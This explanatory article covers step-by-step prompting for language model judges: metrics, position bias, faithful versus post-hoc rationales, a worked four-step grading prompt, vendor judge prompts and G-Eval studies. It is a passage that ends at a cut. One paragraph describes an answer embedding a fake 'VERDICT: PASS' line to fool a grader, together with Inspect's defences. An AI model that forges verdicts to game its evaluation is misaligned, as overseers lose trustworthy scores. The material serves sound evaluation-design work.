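# Step-by-Step Prompting for Language Model Judges

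## Model judges and how their verdicts are measured

A language model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because most open-ended questions have no single correct wording that a simple program could check for. The judge's final output is its verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a preferred answer.

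Some prompts ask the judge for an immediate verdict. Others ask it to write judging steps first, either as free reasoning or in a set order. The four-step prompt, for example, tells the judge to understand the task, analyse the answer, check its accuracy and then conclude. Researchers want to know whether such steps bring verdicts closer to human or reference labels, and whether the steps produce the verdict or merely justify it.

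### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a single block of text. It holds instructions, the original question and the answer or answers to grade, and sometimes a rubric (the written criteria for grading) or a reference answer (a solution known or assumed to be correct). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out three formats that remain in common use:

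- Pointwise judging grades one answer alone: "Rate this reply to the user's question from 1 to 10."
- Pairwise judging compares two answers: "Which reply is better, A or B, or are they tied?"
- Reference-based judging supplies a reference answer: "The correct distance is 42 km. Is this student's solution right?"

Pointwise and pairwise prompts can both include a reference answer. Most prompts also specify the exact form of the verdict, such as a single letter in brackets, so that a program can extract it.

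In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it may miss small differences between answers and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Some criteria do not suit comparison at all. The online guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* gives the example of a response that must stick to a source text. Knowing that the response beats another one does not show whether the source supports it. Reference answers help where a correct solution exists, but someone has to supply them.

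### Steps before the verdict, explanations after it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, written P(next token | prompt, tokens already written). The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

If the judge writes its steps first, the verdict comes from P(verdict | prompt, steps), so the steps can influence it, though the model may still give them little weight. If the judge gives its verdict first, the verdict comes from P(verdict | prompt). Any explanation that follows comes from P(explanation | prompt, verdict) and cannot alter the verdict.

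Some early judging prompts asked for the verdict first. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined a pairwise template that asked for two scores and then a comprehensive explanation. They tested it and a version with the order reversed on 80 questions, using the majority vote of three people as the label. With the explanation first, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 56.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 44.4% to 52.6% with ChatGPT. Both gains fit the argument about token order, but GPT-4's amounts to about three questions out of 80.

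The word "reasoning" gets used for three different things in this field, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others:

- Prompted steps are text that the judge writes before its verdict because the prompt asks for it.
- Thinking mode is a setting in which a model trained to reason writes a long reasoning text before it answers, whether or not the prompt mentions steps.
- An explanation added after the verdict may be useful to a reader, but it cannot have influenced the verdict.

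A judge in thinking mode can therefore reason for thousands of tokens and then return a bare letter that looks like an immediate verdict, so experimenters have to say which setting they used. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges and switched off built-in reasoning in the seven that had it, to keep the comparison even. They caution that their figures do not describe those seven models with thinking on.

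### Accuracy, rank correlation and kappa

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label taken as correct. It suits pass-or-fail verdicts and preferences. For scores on a scale, researchers often use rank correlation, which compares how the judge and human raters order the same items. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

Two versions of rank correlation are common. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both formulas assume no ties. Suppose people rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge swaps only the top two. Rho is then 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

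Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that scores every answer two points too low still gets a perfect 1. It also depends on what is being ranked, because a judge can be good enough to rank models and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. One small judge, Mistral 7B, agreed only moderately with people on individual answers, at 0.66 on a scale that corrects for chance, but its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. A program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer reached 0.99.

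Accuracy has a different weakness, which appears when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

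Suppose people mark 90 of 100 answers as correct, and a judge passes all 100. They agree on 90 answers, so p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 1.0 for "correct" plus 0.1 × 0 for "incorrect", which is also 0.90. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0. The 90% raw agreement came entirely from the high share of correct answers, and the judge caught none of the ten wrong ones. This judge is also useless for estimating a model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that such a judge reports 100% whatever the true figure is.

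Real judges come close to this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would still have an accuracy of about 91%.

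Kappa is also flawed, because its value too depends on the mix of labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends instead measuring pass-or-fail judges by the average of the share of correct answers passed and the share of wrong answers rejected. The table applies all three measures to the judge that passes everything and to a better judge that is right on 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones.

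| Judge | Correct / wrong answers in the set | Accuracy | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 / 10 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Right on 90% of each kind | 90 / 10 | 90% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Right on 90% of each kind | 50 / 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |

The better judge's kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59 even though its behaviour does not change. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for test sets in which one label dominates, including one where human labels agreed on 49 of 50 items. Pairwise tests mostly avoid this problem. If the better answer appears first about half the time, the labels are balanced and plain accuracy is a fair summary, with random guessing scoring 50%.

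Each of these measures is only as good as the labels behind it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people had rated 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change in code) from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. A judge that misses the median rating of such a message is not clearly wrong. The study therefore compared each judge with a human rater, scored against the other people's ratings. The best judges from the original studies still fell below that human baseline overall, and three newer models, including GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the three people matched their own majority vote only 71.7% of the time on average, which makes GPT-4's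 56.5% look less poor.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 80 pairs of answers to judge, each with one answer from the open model Vicuna-13B and one from ChatGPT itself, then repeated the test with the order reversed. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. The two verdicts conflicted for 66 of the 80 pairs. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer instead, and its verdicts conflicted for 37 pairs. The prompt had instructed both judges not to let the order affect their verdicts.

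The bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. When Vicuna's opponent was the much weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4's verdicts conflicted between the two orders on only 4 of 80 pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in newer small models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The bias also varies widely between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the share of verdicts that failed to reverse when the answers were swapped ranged from 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

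Asking a judge the same question again does not expose position bias. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but one position won about 69% of its comparisons. An unbiased judge would give 50%. At the other end, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from the two orders, which raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.7% to 62.5% in a version of their test that already sampled three explanations per pair. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also averages the two orders. Judging both orders doubles the number of comparisons.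 It cancels the advantage of position, but when the verdict flips with the order, the experimenter learns nothing about which answer is better.

### Three benchmarks for judges

Three collections of answer pairs recur in research on judges:

- *RewardBench* (2024) contains prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer each, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024), in *JudgeBench*, introduced, contains difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels that reflect objective correctness.
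- LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), contains pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other does not, though the failing output often looks more appealing.

LLMBar has 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones built to mislead a judge. Human agreement on its labels is unusually high, at 90% for the natural pairs and 95% for the adversarial ones, according to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). JudgeBench has become much easier for the best models. In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on it. In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 66.7% (a kappa of 0.31), while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% (0.88). Step-by-step prompting that helped an older judge may therefore have little room to improve a current one.

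### When a rationale is the reason for the verdict

A rationale is the set of reasons a judge states for its verdict, before or after giving it. It is faithful if it reports what determined the verdict, and post-hoc if it justifies a verdict already settled on other grounds. Either kind of rationale can be true or false of the answer being judged. For example, a judge might say it rejected an essay for a spelling mistake that the essay does contain, when it actually rejected the essay because of the author's name at the top.

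Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 preferred whichever of two answers came first and supported each verdict with accurate remarks. The answers responded to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When answer A came first, GPT-4 judged it more detailed and noted that it covered dress code and language, which B left out. When B came first, GPT-4 judged B more detailed and cited its advice on titles and on avoiding direct eye contact.

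But the answers were identical in both runs, so their contents alone cannot explain why the verdict changed. The order of the answers did change, but neither rationale mentions it. Chance variation between runs could also flip a single verdict, but GPT-4 reversed itself often enough in Zheng and colleagues' wider test that order is the more likely cause. In both runs, GPT-4 wrote its reasons before its verdict, as the prompt required. The order may have influenced which features GPT-4 wrote down, and those features may then have decided the verdict. Or the order may have settled the verdict directly, and GPT-4 then found true points to support it. We cannot tell which happened from the rationales, because they would read the same in both cases.

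## The four-step judging prompt, worked through on one answer

The four-step prompt below is a constructed example for pointwise judging with a pass-or-fail verdict. A program replaces the words in braces with the material for each answer.

> You will grade one answer to a question. Write out all four steps in order.
>
> Question: {question}
>
> Answer: {answer}
>
> Reference solution (may be blank): {reference}
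>
> Rubric: Pass the answer only if its result is correct and it does everything the question asks. Otherwise fail it.
>
> Step 1, understand the task: Restate the question in your own words and list its requirements. Solve it yourself if you can.
>
> Step 2, analyse the answer: For each requirement, describe what the answer does, quoting the words that show it.
>
> Step 3, check accuracy: Test the answer's claims against the reference solution. If there is none, use a calculation that does not rely on the answer's method. Show your work.
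>
> Step 4, conclude: Apply the rubric to your findings. End with one line that reads either VERDICT: PASS or VERDICT: FAIL.

Suppose the question is "A car drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. What is its average speed for the whole trip?" The answer to grade is "(60 + 40)/2 = 50, so the average speed is 50 km/h." The reference is blank.

The answer is wrong. Average speed is total distance divided by total time. The outward drive takes 120/60 = 2 hours and the return takes 120/40 = 3 hours, so the car covers 240 km in 5 hours and averages 48 km/h. Taking the midpoint of the two speeds would work if the car spent equal time at each, but it spends an extra hour at the lower one.

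Two judges could both keep to the format and still reach opposite verdicts, as in these invented outputs:

| Step | Sound steps | Hollow steps |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The question asks for total distance divided by total time. That is 240 km over 2 h + 3 h, or 48 km/h. | The question asks for the average speed of a car that drives out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h. |
| Analyse | The answer gives one speed for the whole trip, in km/h. It gets there by averaging the two speeds. | The answer gives one speed, includes the unit and shows its working. |
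| Check accuracy | In 5 h at 50 km/h the car would cover 250 km, but the trip is 240 km. The speed should be 240/5 = 48 km/h. | (60 + 40)/2 = 50. The calculation is correct. |
| Conclude | The result is wrong. VERDICT: FAIL | The result is correct and the answer is complete. VERDICT: PASS |

Everything in the hollow column is true until the last row. The sum is right, and the answer includes a unit. But the judge never tests the method, which is the only thing wrong with the answer.

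### Understanding the task

The first step is meant to keep the judge from grading an answer to a different question or overlooking a requirement such as a word limit. It also gives the judge something to compare the answer with. In the sound column, the judge writes down what average speed means and gets 48 km/h, which makes an answer of 50 km/h hard to pass. In the hollow column, the judge rearranges the words of the question, so it has committed to nothing that could conflict with the answer in a later step.

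Telling a judge to solve the problem first helps little if the judge can't solve it correctly. If it also averages the two speeds, its solution will match the wrong answer, and its remaining steps will confirm the mistake.

Even when the prompt asks the judge to solve the task itself, every token of the judge's solution depends partly on the answer being judged, because that answer is already in the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the answer until step 2 does not remove it from the text the model is processing. A developer who wants a solution that the answer cannot have influenced has to request it in a separate call that leaves the answer out.

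Some grading prompts make this step impossible. The sample grader in Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* receives a rubric and an answer but not the question. The rubric is just the correct answer, for example that the capital of France is Paris. The judge can compare the answer with the rubric, but it can't check requirements that appear only in the question, such as a request to reply in French.

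### Analysing the answer

In the second step, the judge describes how the answer handles each requirement. Without this step, the judge may rely on a general impression of fluency or thoroughness instead of checking each requirement. Quotations make the description easy to verify, since a person or a program can search the answer for them.

The analysis step and the accuracy check catch different faults. Suppose the question had also asked for the working, and the answer had been only "48 km/h". An accuracy check alone would pass it, but the analysis step should reveal that the working is missing.

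The step fails when the judge writes general praise ("clear and well organised") or credits the answer with something it does not contain. It also fails when the description is accurate but omits what the judge needs to test the method. Both columns of the table describe the answer correctly, but only the sound one mentions that the answer averages the two speeds. The hollow one credits the answer for showing its working without describing that working.

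### Checking accuracy

A check is meant to keep a confident, well-written mistake from passing, so it has to use something from outside the answer, such as a source text, a reference solution or work done from scratch. The hollow check fails because it reuses the answer's formula, so the judge will get 50 however carefully it repeats the calculation.

An independent method gives a different result. For equal distances at speeds u and v, the average speed is 2uv/(u + v), which here is 4,800/100 = 48 km/h. The midpoint (u + v)/2 exceeds this by (u − v)²/(2(u + v)), or 400/200 = 2 km/h. A smaller gap would make the error harder for a judge to catch. With speeds of 60 and 58 km/h, the gap would be less than 0.02 km/h, and a judge that compared rounded results would pass the answer despite its wrong method.

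With a reference solution of 48 km/h, the judge only has to compare two numbers. When correct answers can take many forms, though, a judge may reject one because it looks different from the reference. For example, in its introduction to Evals, a library for testing language models, OpenAI had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 25 database queries. A judge told to reason before answering compared each query with a reference and rejected five.

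One of the rejected queries was supposed to list professionals who live in Indiana or have carried out more than two treatments. The reference query built two lists and merged them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's query made a single list with an "or" condition. If each professional has one row in the table, the two queries return the same people. OpenAI warns in its description of the test set that the judge may mark correct queries wrong because nobody runs them. Running both queries on a suitable database would have been a better check than reasoning about their wording.

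Longer answers also make it harder for a judge to choose which claims to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, says in *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* that responses in its question-answer tests are typically 100 to 400 words long. A response of that length can make a dozen claims. A judge told only to "check accuracy" may check the easy ones and skip the one the conclusion depends on. This is one reason some methods, such as VERDI, check an answer claim by claim.

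### Reaching a verdict that a program can read

In the last step, the judge applies the rubric to its findings and writes the verdict in a fixed form. This should keep the judge from bringing in standards outside the rubric. Even if the first three steps went well, the judge might calculate 48 km/h, note that the answer gives 50, and pass it as close enough. The rubric should therefore specify whether a near miss counts.

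The program that collects the verdicts can also introduce errors. A judge may run out of space before it reaches its verdict, or phrase the verdict in a way the program does not recognise. Anthropic's sample code looks for the word "correct" between two tags and records everything else as "incorrect", which would include a reply that hit the 2,048-token limit halfway through its reasoning. According to AISI's *Scoring Policy*, its open-source testing framework, Inspect, leaves an answer unscored if the verdict is unreadable and drops it from the averages without asking the judge again.

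How unreadable verdicts are counted can change the result noticeably. Suppose a judge passes 60 answers out of 100, fails 30 and returns unreadable verdicts on 10. Counting the unreadable verdicts as failures gives a pass rate of 60%, and dropping them gives 60/90, or 67%. Neither figure is reliable if the judge tends to run out of space on the hardest answers, so the number of unreadable verdicts should be reported with the pass rate.

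An answer can also contain text that looks like a verdict. If a model ended its answer with "VERDICT: PASS", the judge might quote that line, and a carelessly written program could mistake it for the judge's own verdict. AISI's *Model Grading* describes two defences in Inspect. Inspect reads only the last grade in the judge's reply, and its prompt encloses the question, the answer and the grading criterion in markers that carry a random code. Inspect generates the code after the model has written its answer, so the model cannot forge a matching marker. These defences make the default prompts about 150 tokens longer.

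### Three prompts in use

Google Cloud's *Prompting for judge model customization* prints the full pairwise judging prompt from Google's Vertex AI evaluation service. This prompt closely resembles the four-step prompt. The judge lists the instructions in the user's request, including any that the type of task implies, and ranks them by importance. It then checks independently whether each response meets, partly meets or fails each instruction, and must reason before each conclusion. Next, it checks truthfulness, and it ends with a code such as A>B for a win or A=B for a tie.

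The prompt includes instructions for cases that a shorter prompt leaves open. The judge must ignore writing style unless the user asked for a particular one. It checks short responses sentence by sentence, but in longer ones it concentrates on the places where the two responses differ. This saves effort, and a mistake that both responses share would not affect which is better. If the judge cannot tell whether a claim is valid, it must treat the response as having no truthfulness problem. This prevents it from penalizing correct claims it doesn't know, but also prevents it from penalizing invented claims it can't check.

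The prompt also ranks instruction following above truthfulness. Suppose a user asks for the car's average speed in a single line. Response A gives 50 km/h in one line, and response B gives the correct answer, 48 km/h, in five. A judge that follows Google's ranking could prefer A. That ranking may suit creative or formatting tasks, but a developer would want to reverse it for arithmetic.

OpenAI's Evals library lets the judge choose its own reasoning steps. Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals* identifies cot_classify as the recommended one of the library's several grading modes. "Cot" stands for chain of thought, a common name for reasoning written out before an answer. OpenAI's example prompt for judging whether a joke is funny tells the judge to "First reason step by step, then answer yes or no". OpenAI now recommends its hosted evaluation product over the library.

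A longer version of the instruction appears in OpenAI's *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024). The judge must write out its reasoning "in a step by step manner" to be sure of its conclusion, and must "Avoid simply stating the correct answer at the outset." The code of autoevals, a grading library from the company Braintrust, which Socket reproduces, contains the same wording, along with an alternative instruction to print a single choice and no other text. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a similar pair of quiz-grading prompts. Its *cot_template* asks for step-by-step reasoning, and its *context_template* opens with the same instructions but omits that request. Such pairs let a developer compare step-by-step judging with an immediate verdict while changing little else.

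Inspect's default scorer also gives the judge little instruction on method. It calls for chain-of-thought reasoning and then a final line, GRADE: C for correct or GRADE: I for incorrect. Developers can switch on partial credit, which counts as 0.5. Grading tasks differ in their criterion, a text that the developer supplies for each question. If the criterion for the car question is "The answer should be 48 km/h", the judge can easily compare the answer with it. If the developer forgets to supply a criterion, AISI notes, that part of the prompt is empty.

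By default, Inspect also has the model under test grade its own answers unless the developer names a grader. This affects the accuracy check because a model that averaged the two speeds when answering may well do so again when judging. A developer can guard against this with a setting that raises an error when no separate grader is available.

The table sets the three prompts against the four steps.

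| Step | Google's Vertex AI prompt | OpenAI's step-by-step grader | Inspect's default scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | List the instructions and rank them | Left to the judge | Left to the judge |
| Analyse | Check each response against each instruction | Left to the judge | Left to the judge |
| Check accuracy | Compare the responses for factual errors | Compare with an expert answer, if there is one | Compare with the criterion |
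| Conclude | A better, tie or B better | One choice from a list | GRADE: C or GRADE: I |

None of the three includes an instruction to solve the task first. Google's prompt is closest to the constructed one, but a judge could follow it exactly and still produce the hollow check, because the prompt does not require a method independent of the response.

### Steps from the author or from the model

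A developer can write the judging steps or leave them to the model. Anthropic's *Let Claude think (chain of thought prompting) to increase performance* shows the difference with another task, writing emails to a charity's donors. In the basic prompt, the developer tells the model to think step by step. The guided prompt lists the steps: consider which messages might appeal to this donor, then which parts of the charity's programme would, then write the email.

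Fixed steps put every answer through the same procedure, and a colleague can read them and raise objections before grading starts. They take time to write, and steps that suit one quality rarely suit another. In Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation*, the template for coherence has five steps, from identifying the audience to checking that each pronoun has a clear referent. The template for safety has only two, which are to assess the response and then score it. Fixed steps also don't cover problems their author did not foresee. For instance, a general instruction to check the calculation can easily lead the judge to make the same hollow check as in the car example.

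A model can write steps that fit the particular question. For the car question, a good model might propose working out the time for each leg. G-Eval, a judge from 2023, had a model write evaluation steps from the task description and the criteria. Google Cloud's *Evaluation overview* now recommends a related approach to criteria for most purposes, in which a model generates a separate set of pass-or-fail tests for each prompt. But the generated steps or tests can themselves be wrong. If the tests omit a requirement, no answer to that question is checked for it. And if each question has its own tests, a score of 80% on one may not mean the same as 80% on another.

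Google's judge prompt combines the two approaches. Its author fixed the stages, but the judge writes the list of instructions for each request. In the constructed prompt, the judge likewise writes the list of requirements.

### Free text or named fields

The judge can write its steps as prose, with the verdict on the last line, or it can fill in named fields such as "reasons" and "rating". Prose lets the judge go back and correct itself, but the program then has to find the verdict in the text. Inspect's search pattern, for example, allows for bold type, brackets, invisible characters, and an equals sign in place of the colon.

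Fields are easier for a program to read, but the reasoning field has to come before the verdict field. Judge prompts for Amazon's Bedrock service follow this order. One from AWS requires a reasoning field with "step by step reasoning to derive the final answer", followed by an answer field, and forbids any text outside them.

Google's pairwise templates use the opposite order. Steps 1 to 3 are to analyse response A, analyse response B and compare them. Step 4 is to put the preference in one field, and step 5 is to put the reasoning in another. Google Cloud's template requires no written output from the first three steps. If the judge writes only the two fields, in that order and without thinking mode, it gives its verdict before writing any analysis and explains it afterwards, even though the prompt has five steps.

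Software can also limit the choice. In LOTUS, a library for running language models over tables of data, developers cannot combine the built-in reasoning setting with a structured output format. According to LOTUS's *Evaluation Advanced Features*, they should add a reasoning field to the structure instead.

Anthropic advises having the judge think before it decides on a score, then discarding the reasoning. Discarding it keeps stored results small but leaves nothing to inspect when a verdict looks wrong. In the car example, someone who saw only the verdict PASS could not tell which step had failed.

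In a test from OpenAI's 2024 guide, GPT-4o used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate 270 invented answers to reading-comprehension questions, with the correct answer as a reference. Every invented answer deserved a 1. The average rating was about 1.4 without reasons and about 1.7 when the judge filled in a "reasons" field first (95.35% and 92.10% on the guide's own scale, where 100% means a rating of 1 every time). The stored reasons were useful because they showed that GPT-4o was awarding partial credit by its own standards.

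OpenAI then replaced the ten-point scale with five defined categories, such as "contains all the same details" and "there is a disagreement", and kept the reasons. The result rose to 98.15%. The improvement came with a new rubric, so it can't be attributed to the reasons. The test also contained no correct answers, so a judge that gave every answer the lowest score would have reached 100%. Still, judging steps with a vague scale did slightly worse here than no steps at all, which doesn't fit well with the general advice in OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* that reasoning before scoring improves evaluation.

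### One call or several

Judging steps make the judge's output much longer. In OpenAI's test, immediate ratings took 5 tokens each, ratings with reasons averaged 137, and categories with reasons averaged 165. At those rates, judging 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders would take about 10,000 output tokens with immediate ratings and 274,000 with ratings and reasons. Developers pay for the extra tokens. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* (2026), for example, says customers pay standard rates for the model calls behind a judge.

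A developer can go further and give each step its own call. Suppose the instructions, question and answer take up 500 tokens and each step adds 100. A single call uses 500 input tokens and 400 output tokens. Four calls, each of which includes the earlier steps, use 500 + 600 + 700 + 800 = 2,600 input tokens and the same 400 output tokens. The input is about five times as large, and the calls have to run one after another.

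In return, the developer controls what information the judge gets at each step. For the car question, two calls are enough. The first receives only the question and returns 48 km/h, so the answer's 50 km/h cannot influence the calculation. The second receives the question, the answer and the first call's solution, and completes the other steps. However, if the first call makes a mistake, the second may use the wrong solution as a reference and fail a correct answer.

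Inspect's built-in scorers make one request per grader. Developers can name several models, each of which grades the whole answer separately. A grade stands only if more than half of the models return it, so if one of three judges passes an answer, another fails it and the third returns something unreadable, the answer goes unscored. Three judges of similar price cost roughly three times as much as one. Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes, but if two of the three accept (60 + 40)/2 as the average speed, the wrong answer still passes.

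## G-Eval and MT-Bench, two step-by-step judges of 2023

G-Eval and the MT-Bench judge, both from 2023, are common reference points for step-by-step judging. G-Eval scores texts such as summaries, and the MT-Bench judge compares chatbot answers. Their best-known results used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Later re-tests are more useful today because they began to separate the effect of the steps from that of the rest of the prompt.

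### How G-Eval arrives at a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) described a pointwise judge that works in three stages. First, a developer writes a short introduction to the task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary. The prompt ends with "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. For coherence, it wrote three steps: read the article and identify its key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.

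In the second stage, the developer puts this list into the prompt for every summary, along with the criterion, the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", and the judge fills in a number. In the third stage, a program turns the probabilities the judge gave each possible number into a final score.

The judge writes no reasoning about the summary it is grading, although Liu and colleagues call the list of steps a chain of thought. The model writes the steps before it is given any summary, and G-Eval uses the same list for every summary. The judge therefore gives its verdict immediately, and any benefit from the steps comes from fuller instructions. The steps can even conflict with the answer form. In the prompt for judging whether a chatbot's reply is engaging, the third generated step is to explain the rating briefly, but the form allows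 only a score.

The final score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Liu and colleagues weighted the scores because judges tend to give most texts the same number, such as 3 out of 5, and rarely use decimals even when asked, so many texts tie. The invented example below shows how the weighting separates two summaries that would both get a 3 if the program took the most likely score.

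| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Summary B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.6 |

For summary A, the sum is 0.10 × 2 + 0.60 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 = 3.2.

GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead. For summary A, that might give two 2s, twelve 3s and six 4s, which again average 3.2. With this spread of scores, the average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.13, so a gap of 0.1 between two summaries could easily be chance.

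The weighting also helps only when the judge spreads its probability over more than one score. If the judge puts all its probability on 3, the weighted score is exactly 3 and the ties return. This is a drawback for judges that reason before scoring, because reasoning tends to narrow the distribution, as the next section describes.

### What the generated steps added

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. People had rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table gives Spearman's rho between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings.

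| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 |
| With task description and criterion | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 |
| With description, criterion and generated steps | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |

The paper reports averages of 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. Its four columns actually average 0.536 and 0.520, but the steps add about 0.015 either way. Describing the task and the criterion raised the average by about 0.05, more than three times as much as the steps did.

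For GPT-4, probability weighting made about as much difference as the steps. It mattered more for the weaker GPT-3.5, whose average correlation was 0.401 with weighting and 0.346 without. GPT-4's Kendall's tau, however, was lower with weighting (0.418) than without (0.446). Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, since a pair of summaries with equal scores counts neither for nor against the judge.

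G-Eval still favored machine-written text despite the steps. In a separate test, it gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even when human judges had preferred the writers' versions. Researchers have since tried G-Eval on competition proofs, as a later section describes.

### Chiang and Lee's re-test

A gap of less than 0.02 could be chance, and it might not carry over to another model. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, checked both possibilities with ChatGPT as the judge. They measured agreement with Pearson's r, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line and, like rank correlation, runs from −1 to 1. They also varied what the judge had to write. These are their results on SummEval:

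| Required output | Generated steps in the prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Yes | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only | No | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Any form of reply | No | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | No | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | No | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

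Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of G-Eval's steps. The steps helped on coherence, consistency and relevance and hurt on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On a second collection, Topical-Chat, which has 360 conversational replies, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria. On the fourth, whether the reply used a supplied fact, they lowered the correlation from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

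In the lower rows, asking for an analysis before the score raised the correlation on coherence from 0.344 to 0.635. The analysis may not fully explain this gain, because asking for the score first and an explanation afterwards also raised the correlation, to 0.557, and an explanation written afterwards cannot influence the score. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better overall. They suggest that a model told to explain its score picks one that is easier to explain, though they did not test this.

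The third row makes the analysis look even less essential. Here Chiang and Lee replaced "score only" with an open question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number, but its correlation with human ratings rose on three of the four criteria. This change of wording had a larger effect than G-Eval's steps had with GPT-4, even though it added no reasoning to most replies. The prompts "give only a score" and "reason, then give a score" differ in wording as well as in reasoning, so the whole difference in their results can't be attributed to the reasoning.

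Chiang and Lee also could not reproduce G-Eval's published correlations, even with the official code and GPT-4's saved replies. They found that the saved replies for fluency came from a prompt without the generated steps, although Liu and colleagues had reported that the steps improved fluency the most. The published fluency prompt also used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters had used 1 to 5.

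That mismatch was especially harmful when ChatGPT analysed the summary before scoring it, probably because it then followed the written criteria more closely. Judging steps can make a judge follow its rubric more strictly, which helps only if the rubric matches the one people used.

### Three prompts for judging mathematics

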